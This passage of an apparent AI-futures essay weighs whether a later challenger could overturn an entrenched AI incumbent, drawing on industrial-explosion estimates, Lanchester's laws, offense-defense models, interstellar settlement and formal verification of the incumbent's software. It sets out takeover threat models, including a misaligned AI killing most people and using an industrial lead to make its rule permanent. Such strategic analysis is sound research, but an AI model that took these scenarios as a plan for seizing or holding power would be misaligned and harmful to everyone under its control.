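### The end of new inventions

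New technology has often disrupted the rule of those in power. MacAskill points out that this disruption ends at technological maturity. Advanced AI would also predict and manage environmental disasters, and help rulers avoid the mistakes that led earlier rulers to lose power.

Before technology reaches its limits, a weaker side can hope to discover something the stronger side has missed. Castles and trench warfare each favored defenders until attackers found new methods. Once no new methods are left, the balance between offense and defense is fixed by the laws of physics. If it strongly favored defense, as MacAskill thinks it might between star systems, a challenger could indefinitely keep any territory it already held, but the incumbent could also keep its much larger share. If it favored offense, the side with more machines would have the advantage. The challenger could not count on a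 new weapon to make up for its smaller numbers, because the incumbent would already have every weapon worth building.

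## How fast would the incumbent's industrial lead grow?

If numbers decide the contest once technology stops improving, the incumbent's position depends on how fast it can build factories, mines and power plants. These grow slowly today, partly because every new factory needs workers, who can't be manufactured. If AI-controlled robots could do all physical work, including building robots and factories, output could feed back into more growth, a process called the industrial explosion.

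### From human hands to nanotechnology

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. Once a company has trained a powerful model, it can run millions of copies almost at once, but building millions of humanoid robots takes years even after the design is perfected. Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

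During the stage of AI-directed human labor, people still do the physical work while AI systems watch through cameras and microphones, advise each worker and coordinate whole industries. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better work by individuals would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Together these make a twelvefold gain, which they round to tenfold. The gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

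In the stage of autonomous robot factories, machines replace the workers. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The network as a whole would reproduce, though no single robot would copy itself, and growth would compound from then on.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things, such as bacteria, generally reproduce faster than large ones, so growth could speed up again.

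A misaligned incumbent might have to skip the first stage, which requires a large and cooperative human workforce. By 2025, manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. An AI that killed most people at that point would have eliminated the people who might build a challenger, but also nearly all of its own workforce.

### How long would the first doublings take?

Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates, both assuming present-day machinery and plenty of AI to run it. One compares the value factories produce with the value of their equipment and buildings. In 2022, each dollar of physical capital in American manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value, so the sector could in principle reproduce its capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this time by a factor of two to four.

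The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factories, and doubling the number of robots so quickly would mean building new factories within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace expensive human engineers. One passage in their appendix gives the looser figure of "a few years".

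*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar result with much more detailed data. The US government publishes tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others (input-output tables), and companion tables that record the equipment each industry holds. Binder replaces the workers in these tables with robots and computers, then calculates the fastest the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything.

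Suppose that in a single industry, $100 worth of machinery produces $90 worth of goods a year. If $20 of that goes into materials and $10 replaces worn-out parts, $60 remains for new machinery. With continuous reinvestment, the stock of machinery grows at 60 percent a year and doubles in about 14 months. Binder's calculation does the same for all industries together and finds the mix at which they can all grow at the same rate.

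Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of nine months if machines run every hour of the week, or 1.2 years at the pace factories could sustain in an emergency. These estimates allow for poorer ores, a costlier power supply and construction delays. The third part also assumes cheaper, short-lived equipment and the best production methods of any period since 1947, which shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months.

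These are rates for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, so Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. An incumbent that had just taken power would therefore not yet have an overwhelming industry, unless it had prepared one beforehand or had much better technology.

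All of these estimates assume full automation, and most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth nearly that much. Binder replies that forecasting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, whereas automating research alone might not.

Binder's answer to partial automation is less reassuring for an incumbent. He argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to that one. An AI that had killed or alienated those people could not rely on them. One commenter on the series suspected that advanced chips could also hold growth back, because the industry that makes them is very complex and has long lead times. Binder doubted this because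 chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, but he had not examined the industry in detail.

### How fast could growth become?

Production usually becomes cheaper with experience. Davidson and Hadshar infer from the records of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The robot population would then grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years, instead of nine years at a constant growth rate.

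Davidson and Hadshar consider days or weeks a reasonable minimum doubling time for machines, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses physics to derive a limit on economic growth. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and supplies 10 megajoules a day needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than they can supply the energy to make new ones. Binder estimates that solar power takes about 1.6 years to generate that energy with current technology, mainly because manufacturers build panels to last for decades. He sketches a thin plastic film that rolls out over the ground and lasts one year. Even with batteries and a 1,000-kilometer power line included, it would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days.

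Binder calculates that the power supply could double in ten days to a month at the fastest, including the factories and the delays in moving materials. Robots and chips have longer supply chains and might grow more slowly. Binder cannot rule out doubling within several days if nanotechnology did everything locally and needed no power lines. Monthly doubling is therefore close to a calculated physical limit, and weekly doubling would require machines that nobody has designed.

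### From a head start to a resource ratio

If the challenger follows the same growth path as the incumbent but starts a time L later, and resources double every T, the resource ratio is

2^(L/T).

If industrial capacity doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the incumbent four times the later AI's capacity. The table shows the ratio for a six-month head start and how soon growth would reach the Earth's limits.

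| Doubling time | Ratio from a six-month head start | Time to grow 330-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 8.4 years |
| 6 months | 2 | 4.2 years |
| 1 month | 64 | 8.4 months |
| 1 week | about 67 million | about 2 months |

The last column comes from Binder's figures for solar power. In his estimate, panels covering all land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times the 18 or so that the world now uses. Known reserves of iodine and cesium would run out earlier, at around 100 terawatts, and tin at around 1,000, though Binder expects substitutes or new sources for at least some of them. Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots could use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or 10,000 terawatts. That would power 100 trillion humanoid robots, more than 10,000 for every person alive.

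An incumbent that started with all of today's industry therefore could not become 67 million times larger on Earth. Its lead over a challenger could still exceed that figure, because the limit applies only to the incumbent's total resources. If a hidden challenger had 18 megawatts, a millionth of the world's present consumption, an incumbent that covered all land would have about 330 million times as much power.

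The formula also assumes that the challenger has room to grow. With yearly doubling, an incumbent that began with today's industry would be using less than half a percent of the available energy after six months, and most of the world would still be undeveloped when the challenger began. With monthly doubling, the incumbent would be using about a fifth of that energy. With weekly doubling, it would have covered all land four months before the challenger began, and the challenger could grow only by taking territory from it.

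At the slower growth rates, the starting position matters more than the delay. If the incumbent seized half of the world's factories and the challenger later started with 1 percent, the incumbent would have 50 times as many factories before any growth. If the incumbent's industry doubled every year, a six-month delay would raise that ratio only to about 70.

Unequal saving would widen the gap further. In Binder's example, two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. A misaligned incumbent might spend nothing on human consumption, while an aligned challenger would have to feed the people in its care.

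### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) asks whether a leading country could become dominant through growth alone, without attacking anyone. It considers two routes, growing superexponentially and seizing unclaimed resources.

For superexponential (faster than exponential) growth, Davidson uses the curve

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

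where Y₀ is a country's initial output and k is the same for everyone. A larger economy grows faster on this curve, so its share keeps rising. Suppose two economies start with 60 and 40 percent of world output. When the larger one has doubled, it is twice the size of the smaller. When it has grown tenfold, it is 6 times the size, and when it has grown a hundredfold, 51 times.

Davidson attaches several conditions. The leader needs more than half of world output, because countries that trade grow as one economy and the others could otherwise form a bloc and outgrow it. It must also accept a temporary loss when it stops trading, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Above all, it has to keep the others from copying its technology. Davidson finds this the hardest condition, because a government would have to stop its own companies from making many profitable sales. He also notes that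 the United States is not a perfectly coordinated actor whose main goal is to outgrow the world. A single misaligned AI could be such an actor, and it would have no companies to restrain.

The other route is to expand into space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the solar system, unless whoever arrives first can take nearly everything. But even proportional shares would make a temporary lead permanent, because a country that claimed 90 percent while it was ahead would keep that share after the others caught up.

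Kokotajlo thought Davidson's conditions were too strict. He argued that even a small country with a six-month lead could outgrow everyone else if the intelligence explosion was fast enough and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Even an embargo might not stop it, depending on how many factories and raw materials it needed to start a robot economy. Human engineers would take months or years to copy a new product, and if the leader was progressing at 100 times the normal speed, the product would be obsolete by then.

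Davidson answered that the followers would have AI as well. Once software progress slowed, their systems would be nearly as good as the leader's, and they could catch up if the industrial explosion still had years to run. Established companies could also bargain. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, could refuse a poor offer and deal with the runner-up six months later. Kokotajlo expected a superintelligence to get around ASML by stealing its data, buying the company or outbidding it for its suppliers. Davidson thought that would take many months, but he conceded that ASML could not hold out if the leader sabotaged the followers for years, which he considered Kokotajlo's best argument.

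Binder and Kokotajlo both accepted that a leader with more than half of the world's useful physical capital could outgrow the rest. They disagreed about whether robots would multiply fast enough for the leader to reach that share within six months. A country with 5 percent of the world's industry would need to grow 19-fold to match all the others, even if the others did not grow. To do that in six months, its industry would have to double about every six weeks, several times faster than Binder's estimate for known production methods. Kokotajlo's scenario therefore depends on major new manufacturing technology arriving almost immediately. An incumbent that already controlled most of the world's industry would not need that technology to outgrow the rest.

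### Could any latecomer close the gap?

Davidson and Kokotajlo discussed rivals that exist from the beginning. In an online debate about aligned AI, one participant applied similar reasoning to any AI built later. An aligned AI that people could trust with research, industry and security forces would reach the limits of technology and build an industrial base from unclaimed resources in space. A later misaligned AI could never close the industrial gap, even if its technology became just as good. The older AI could deploy millions of interceptors against each attempted nuclear attack. If some technology allowed a small actor to destroy a much larger civilization, the larger one would discover it first and could enforce a ban.

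The participant meant this as a reason for hope, but the argument doesn't depend on the incumbent's aims. A misaligned incumbent would be equally well protected from aligned challengers, provided that superior resources can stop an attack and the incumbent keeps control of those resources.

Another participant objected that people would be frightened of an AI expanding into space and would not permit it for a long time, and that an aligned AI would have to respect that. This could delay an aligned incumbent, but a misaligned one would not ask for permission. The participant also objected that an AI, aligned or not, might be powerful enough to take over the world long before it could build a large industry in space.

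That interval is a challenger's best opportunity, and its length depends on the doubling time. Growing from the energy the Earth can supply to a billion times as much takes about 30 doublings, which is 30 years at one doubling a year but two and a half years at one a month. A challenger that appeared early in that period could still compete for undeveloped land and energy. If it appeared after the incumbent had captured most of the sun's output, the incumbent would have about a billion times its resources, even if the challenger held the whole Earth.

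## What does a larger industrial base buy in a physical war?

An incumbent with ten times as many factories as the challenger can build roughly ten times as many weapons. How much that helps depends on how the two sides fight. In some battles the larger force can use all its weapons at once, while in others it can't bring most of them to the front or find targets for them. Two families of models help compare these cases. Lanchester's laws track each side's losses during a battle, and contest success functions convert each side's total effort into a chance of winning.

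### Lanchester's laws

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, compared ancient battles with modern ones. Soldiers with swords fought mostly one against one, so a larger army could not use its extra men until someone in front of them fell. Suppose the challenger has x fighters of quality a, and the incumbent has y fighters of quality b. For every fighter the challenger loses, the incumbent loses a/b on average, so the quantity

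a·x − b·y

keeps the same value throughout the battle. If it is positive, the challenger wins. Under this linear law, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by its numbers. A challenger with a tenth of the incumbent's numbers needs ten times the quality per fighter to be an equal match.

Guns changed this because many soldiers can fire at the same target. Each side then loses fighters at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting:

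rate of change of x = −b·y

rate of change of y = −a·x

Multiplying the first rate by a·x and the second by b·y gives the same result, −a·b·x·y. It follows that a·x² and b·y² shrink equally fast, and the difference

a·x² − b·y²

stays constant. This is the square law, under which strength is quality multiplied by the square of numbers. A challenger with a tenth of the numbers now needs 100 times the quality. It has a tenth as many fighters, and each of them faces ten times as much fire.

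Under the square law, an army gains by fighting the enemy one part at a time. If 1,000 soldiers fight 500 of equal quality, the larger force destroys the smaller and has 866 left. If another 500 enemy soldiers then arrive, the survivors destroy them too and have 707 left. Under the linear law, the same two battles would leave no survivors on either side.

Lanchester applied the square law to Admiral Nelson's plan for the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, which assumed 40 British ships against 46 French and Spanish ones. Under that law, the larger fleet would have the advantage in a single general battle. Nelson planned to attack the rear 23 enemy ships with 32 of his own while the other 8 held up the front half. The law predicts that the 32 would win with about 22 left, and that the 8 would lose but reduce the front half to slightly fewer than 22. The smaller fleet would gain a narrow advantage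 if the two halves of the larger one could not help each other in time.

The square law also requires each side to see what it is shooting at. If both sides fire blindly into an area, a larger force presents more targets, which cancels the benefit of its extra guns, and the linear law applies again. Lanchester imagined 100 machine gunners, each with the firepower of 16 riflemen, against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, the riflemen lose 16 men for every gunner and are certain to lose the battle. If they charge to close range and lose half their men on the way, the remaining 600 have a strength under the square law of 600², or 360,000, against the gunners' 16 × 100², or 160,000, and they win. The larger force is therefore better off fighting where it can aim. If a challenger outnumbered 10 to 1 could keep both sides firing blindly, it would need only 10 times its opponent's quality, instead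 of 100 times.

### From certain defeat to a small chance

Lanchester's equations leave nothing to luck. Economists often use a formula that does, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 for contests such as lobbying, where rivals spend money to win a prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied it to conflict in general, including war. If the challenger commits resources x and the incumbent commits y, the challenger's success is

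p = x^m / (x^m + y^m).

The exponent m measures how strongly the outcome depends on having more resources. Hirshleifer (2000) calls m the decisiveness parameter in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*.

| Incumbent's resources : challenger's | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 41% | 33% | 20% |
| 10 : 1 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 : 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

A challenger facing odds of 1,000 to 1 with m at 0.5 does better than one facing 10 to 1 with m at 2, so the resource ratio is of little use without some idea of m. The percentages can mean either the chance of winning everything or the share of the prize that each side ends up with. For people who depend on the challenger, a 9 percent chance of victory would be a desperate gamble, whereas a secure 9 percent of the Earth could support a civilization.

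Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's laws as the limit in which m becomes infinite, because the stronger side always wins. The square law is therefore not the case where m is 2, despite its name. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya show that economists can derive Tullock's formula from several sets of assumptions. This makes the formula less arbitrary, but nobody has measured m for a war between machines.

Hirshleifer also proposed a second formula, in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

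p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))).

He expects it to fit better where there are refuges, information is incomplete and the winner becomes tired or distracted. With k at 0.04, a side that commits nothing against an opponent that commits 100 keeps almost 2 percent of the spoils, because even an unopposed winner has to find and collect them.

Under this second formula, the weaker side's chance of success falls when both sides grow in proportion. With 10 units against 100, the challenger's chance is 2.7 percent. With 100 against 1,000, it is practically zero, although the ratio is the same. If this formula held during an industrial explosion, a challenger could grow at the same rate as the incumbent and still end up with almost no chance of winning. However, k might fall as armies became larger, since one extra drone matters less in a swarm of a million than in a swarm of ten.

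### Do real battles fit?

Lanchester supported his square law with well-known victories, such as the one near Verona where Napoleon defeated two Austrian armies that had not yet joined up. These examples illustrate the law but don't test it, because Lanchester chose cases in which concentration had worked.

He expected the law to suit air combat especially well, because aircraft can attack a single opponent from above, below and every side. Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014), in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, examined data from several air campaigns and found that air combat did not follow the law. They found a consistent asymmetry between attack and defense, which they argue air forces have overlooked because their theories emphasize attacking with massed forces.

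Hirshleifer cites the military historian Trevor Dupuy's study of land combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. Extra forces generally helped most when the two sides were nearly equal. The gains peaked slightly away from exact equality, which Dupuy attributed to German units being more effective. This pattern fits Hirshleifer's difference formula better than Lanchester's laws, under which the result switches abruptly from certain defeat to certain victory.

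All this evidence comes from human armies of broadly comparable size, not from contests at 1,000 to 1. The requirement of 100 times the quality is therefore best treated as applying only to an open battle with perfect aim.

### What would make numbers decisive between machines?

The advantage of a larger industrial base depends mostly on how many of its weapons can fight at once. A million drones that can all fire on one base get the full benefit of their numbers, but if they have to enter a tunnel three at a time, most of them contribute nothing until those in front are gone. An incumbent would therefore gain the most from its industry in open terrain, in the air and in near-Earth space.

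A defender with more machines can lose its advantage if it has too little warning to gather them before an attack. Suppose the incumbent spreads 1,000 machines evenly over 100 sites, and the challenger attacks the sites in turn with a force of 100. By the square law, 100 garrisons of 10 fighting one after another have a combined strength of 100 × 10², or 10,000. This equals the challenger's 100², so the incumbent's tenfold advantage in numbers has disappeared. If the garrisons had enough warning to assemble, their strength would be 1,000², 100 times the challenger's. Even when a warning travels at the speed of light, reinforcements take time to arrive, so the incumbent would want large reserves close to whatever it needed to protect.

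Dispersal can also help the challenger. If the challenger had 1,000 small workshops and the incumbent had a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, ten would survive on average. If the survivors could double their number every year, there would be 1,000 again in less than seven years. This assumes the incumbent finds each workshop separately, but a single captured list of locations could expose them all. Small workshops may also be unable to make advanced chips.

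Distance reduces the force an attacker can deliver. If nine-tenths of an expedition's mass has to be fuel and transport, an attacker with a tenfold advantage at home only matches the defender at the target. Defenders also have their repair shops and power plants nearby.

Finally, m depends on whether destroying something takes fewer resources than protecting it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "many-to-one" problem, in which the defender has to secure many weak points while the attacker needs to succeed at only one. Intelligent weapons could make this worse for the defender. The Dupuy Institute quotes Alexander Kott, chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, who expects trenches and bunkers to offer less protection around 2050 because munitions will be able to maneuver into them, but the institute adds that cover and concealment might become even more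 important. An incumbent with factories everywhere has more weak points than anyone else, so the side with more machines does not always benefit when destruction is easier than protection.

### What changes when both sides build more?

A defender that can afford to cover every weak point does not have the many-to-one problem. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) therefore argues that the offense-defense balance changes with the amount both sides spend. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half a border, but a wall twice as long may stop the attack. The paper's example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940 because they did not extend along the Belgian border. France apparently didn't extend them partly because of the cost, so the defense might have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

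In their model of an invasion, the border has ten crossings, each with room for at most 1,000 machines from either side. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to take a crossing and loses two machines for every defending machine there.

| Machines on each side | Crossings attacked | Defenders at each crossing | Attackers that get through |
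|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 400 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 500 | 0 |

When both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first because a larger force can exploit gaps in the defense. With further investment, the defender benefits because it can fill those gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in searches for software flaws. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds five at random, the attacker will usually know of two or three that the defender missed. If both sides find all ten, the defender can patch every flaw the attacker knows about.

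In the invasion model, a challenger with 5,000 machines could stop an incumbent with 50,000, because the extra machines would not fit through the crossings. But the model covers only one round of fighting. An incumbent with ten times the industry could lose its first wave and send a second before the challenger had replaced its lost defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that several rounds would usually leave the basic pattern unchanged, though they had not examined this in depth. For two sides this unequal, replacing losses might well matter more than the width of the crossings.

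Missile defense behaves differently. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a formula in which A missiles face D interceptors. Each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, and each missile that gets through has a chance Q of hitting. The expected number of hits is

Q·A·(1 − P)^(D/A).

If P is 90 percent, Q is 100 percent and there is one interceptor per missile, then one missile gets through in an attack of 10, and 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. A target that ten hits would destroy therefore survives the smaller attack but not the larger one, even though the number of interceptors grew in proportion. The defender could in theory surround the target with a wall of interceptors, but they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might manage this better, because they can hover, coordinate and destroy several attackers in succession. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but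 far from certain that large swarms would eventually favor defense.

A larger industrial base gives a side more interceptors per incoming missile. In a missile war, a tenfold advantage in production can protect that side almost completely and leave its opponent with almost no protection. Suppose each interceptor works half the time. If the challenger fires 100 missiles and the incumbent has 1,000 interceptors, the incumbent can try to intercept each missile ten times, and there is only about a one-in-ten chance that any missile gets through. If the incumbent fires 1,000 missiles at a challenger with 100 interceptors, about 950 get through.

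### Can better technology outweigh numbers?

In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the value of a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had time to dig in. The American-led coalition had about as many troops, tanks and guns as Iraq, or fewer, though a common rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three to five times the strength of a dug-in defender. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, it lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

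He attributes this to better sensors, guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The Iraqis could understand all of these technologies. He suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage, because AI researchers would make decades of military progress in that time.

The square law gives a rough estimate of this advantage. If both sides began with similar numbers of tanks, such losses imply that each coalition tank was worth between 50 and 100 Iraqi ones, depending on how many Iraq had at the start. Under the square law, that would offset being outnumbered by a factor of 7 to 10. The comparison is crude, since aircraft destroyed many of the tanks, but it suggests that even a lead of decades would not offset being outnumbered 1,000 to 1 in open battle.

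Much of the coalition's advantage may also have come from its training and tactics rather than its technology. According to the Dupuy Institute, Dupuy could not identify any weapon, except strategic nuclear weapons, that had decisively changed warfare unless soldiers also changed how they used it. An AI could perhaps work out new tactics in simulation much faster than an army can, so the delay between getting a new weapon and learning to use it well might be shorter in a war between machines.

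The two sides in the Gulf War had similar numbers but very different technology. A late challenger might instead have technology as good as the incumbent's but far fewer machines. The war is good evidence that an incumbent with a large technological lead could destroy a challenger's army with few losses, but it provides no evidence about a war between equally advanced sides.

The coalition also had a limited aim. It drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait but left Iraq's government in power. To rule out any future challenge, an incumbent would have to keep its opponent from ever rebuilding.

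### Could settled star systems hold out forever?

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that star systems might be easy to defend. If so, the way settlers first divide them could last indefinitely, apart from trades and gifts. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at near light speed to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If each system belonged to whoever reached it first, the most powerful group when settlement began would keep nearly everything.

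MacAskill assumes this strong defensive advantage without showing that it would exist. Distance offers some support for it. An attack fleet travelling at half the speed of light takes 20 years to cross ten light-years. The light from its launch arrives after ten years, so the defender has ten more to prepare. The attacker can also bring only what it can accelerate and later slow down, while the defender can draw on a whole star.

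But a fast enough attacker gives much less warning. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the same journey leaves defenders only about 37 days between seeing the launch and being attacked. An attacker that only wants to destroy does not need to slow down, and a one-kilogram projectile at that speed carries as much energy as about 130 million tons of TNT. Planets follow predictable orbits and cannot dodge it. Defenders could spread out over millions of small, moving habitats, but it is hard to say how many would survive. It may therefore be much easier to stop an invader from taking over a star system than to protect the system from damage.

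An attacking incumbent that held 1,000 star systems could also send a fleet from each, timed to arrive together. If each fleet were as strong as the challenger's entire defense, the challenger would face odds of 1,000 to 1, and a defensive advantage of 100 to 1 would not save it. Unless the defender can fill every gap, as in the invasion model, its advantage has to be greater than the resource ratio.

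Both sides would also begin settling space from the same solar system. If the incumbent sent spacecraft to every destination a year before the challenger, they would normally arrive a year earlier, and the challenger could overtake them only with faster craft. If the incumbent's craft flew at 99 percent of the speed of light and the challenger's at 99.9 percent, the challenger's would arrive first at stars more than about 110 light-years away. But they would need about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram, and the incumbent could use equally fast craft if it expected a race. It could also prevent the challenger from launching anything at all.

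### A strong defense protects both sides

If an attacker needs 1,000 times the defender's resources to win, an incumbent with 99 percent of all resources could not conquer a challenger that held the remaining 1 percent in separate territory. The challenger could not free the people under the incumbent's rule either.

The challenger would not have to spend much on its defense. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how many weapons to build and whether to attack. When defense is very strong, a few weapons are enough to deter an attack, so the challenger could devote most of its resources to the people in its care. In the model, a moderate advantage for offense is worse than a very large one, because deterrence requires many weapons and any wars that still break out are large.

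Technology that makes defense easy would guarantee the survival of a challenger that already holds territory, but it wouldn't help one that has none. Without territory, it would have no border to hold, and the incumbent could easily defend any factory the challenger tried to capture, so gaining a foothold would be almost impossible.

If offense is strong instead, neither side is safe. A small challenger could do enormous damage, since the incumbent would have far more to protect. But an incumbent with 1,000 times the challenger's resources could lose 90 percent of them and still be 100 times as large. To win, the challenger would have to destroy nearly everything before the incumbent struck back. Byrnes also expects aligned systems to be more reluctant than misaligned ones to use such destructive weapons.

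A challenger relying on defense would therefore need its own territory before the incumbent could close off every place to settle, and that territory would have to be self-sufficient. A settlement on Mars with its own mines, power plants and chip factories might hold out, but a fortress that bought its spare parts from the incumbent would last only until those parts ran out.

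## Could the incumbent make its software impossible to break into?

A challenger that could not destroy the incumbent's machines might still take control of them. If a million drones ran the same software, one flaw in it could give the challenger control of them all. Today's software has many such flaws, but engineers can already prove mathematically that some programs are free of certain kinds of flaw. An incumbent with years to spare could extend such proofs to much more of its software.

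### How to prove something about a program

Formal verification requires a program, a specification (a precise statement of what the program must do), a proof that the program meets the specification, and a checker that examines the proof.

Suppose a routine copies incoming messages into a buffer, a strip of memory with eight slots numbered 0 to 7. If it kept writing after slot 7, it would overwrite whatever came next in memory, and attackers have often used such mistakes to insert their own code. The specification therefore requires the routine to write only to slots 0 to 7, whatever the message.

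The routine sets a counter i to 0. While characters remain and i is less than 8, it writes the next character to slot i and adds 1 to i. We can prove that this meets the specification. Because i starts at 0 and only increases, it is never negative. The routine also checks that i is less than 8 before every write. Since i is a whole number, every write goes to a slot from 0 to 7.

If the programmer had typed "at most 8" instead of "less than 8", the ninth character of a message would go to slot 8. A tester who tried only messages of up to eight characters would miss the error, because those would still work. The proof would fail, because a number that is at most 8 isn't always at most 7.

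The checker is a small program that compares each step of the proof with fixed rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, whether a careless student or a dishonest AI. *Lean*, a presentation on a widely used proof language of that name, explains that users need to trust only the language's small core, which has several independent versions.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. A microkernel is a kernel made as small as possible. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) published what they believed was the first proof of this kind for a complete, general-purpose kernel. The verified part now has about 10,000 lines of C.

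The central proof shows that the C code does exactly what the specification describes, a property called functional correctness. For some processors, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that a program running on the kernel cannot, without permission, change another program's data (integrity), interfere with its access to resources (availability) or learn its secrets (confidentiality). Not every proof is available for every processor and configuration.

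*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes another property, authority confinement, which means that no program can ever gain more permissions than the system's written policy allows. Suppose a drone's camera software and flight controls share a computer, and the policy lets the camera software only send messages to a third program. Attackers who completely took over the camera software could send that program nonsense, but they could not change the flight controls' data.

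According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in its verified code since 2009. During that time, its developers found small defects in every type of code and assumption that the proofs left out, including the boot code and assumptions about hardware. This is the project's own record, but the verified and unverified code come from the same team and the same system, so it is good evidence that the proofs account for the difference.

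### Attacking a verified helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach in a program called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). In 2013, professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Researchers then developed their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers applied them to the helicopter (Fisher, *DARPA's HACMS Program*).

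According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code and divided its mission computer into isolated partitions. After they did the same to the helicopter, the attackers had six weeks to break into it and failed. DARPA then gave the attackers access to the partition that ran the camera, and they could not break out of it.

The team repeated the test in flight in February 2017, with pilots aboard. The attackers used rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation. DARPA claims that nobody has hacked the system since.

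The trial shows that verified isolation can stop skilled human attackers, even when they start with some access to the system. But six weeks of attacks by one human team is very little compared with what a superintelligence could attempt. The researchers had also verified only the most critical parts and isolated the rest, and their tools did not prove that the whole helicopter was secure.

### Why a proof could end the race

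In ordinary software, attackers and defenders race to find the same flaws, and the many-to-one problem gives a more intelligent attacker a large advantage. A proof removes that advantage for whatever it covers. However intelligent the attacker is, it cannot find a message that makes the copying routine write to slot 8, just as it cannot find two even numbers with an odd sum.

Proving that software meets its specification can rule out attacks that the specification never mentions. Suppose the developers of an online service that adds positive numbers have proved only that every answer is positive. If some input let attackers run any code they liked on the service, they could make it answer zero. That would contradict the proof, so no such input exists. The same reasoning works for any specification that rules out at least one thing the attackers' code could do. Defenders therefore do not need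 to anticipate new methods of attack.

The argument is weaker for partial break-ins. Attackers who could read the service's memory but not change it might steal every number it had ever added. All its answers would still be positive, so the proof would hold.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defends a similar view in *A shallow dive into formal verification* (2026). He considers AI that finds flaws automatically a severe but temporary problem, after which defenders will be better off than before. He disagrees with some security experts, who believe that protecting a system now means spending more on AI than the attackers do. He expects software to divide into a small, verified core that controls everything important and a large, insecure remainder that runs in isolation with few permissions.

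Buterin thinks verification works best when a goal is much easier to state than to achieve. For example, an AI could write a very fast program that no human can read, along with a slow, readable version, and prove that both always give the same result. People would then only have to check the readable version.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, the defender has the advantage once both sides have found every flaw. A complete proof about its software would give an incumbent the same advantage without a search for flaws, as long as it proved the right properties.

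### What has AI done to the cost of proofs?

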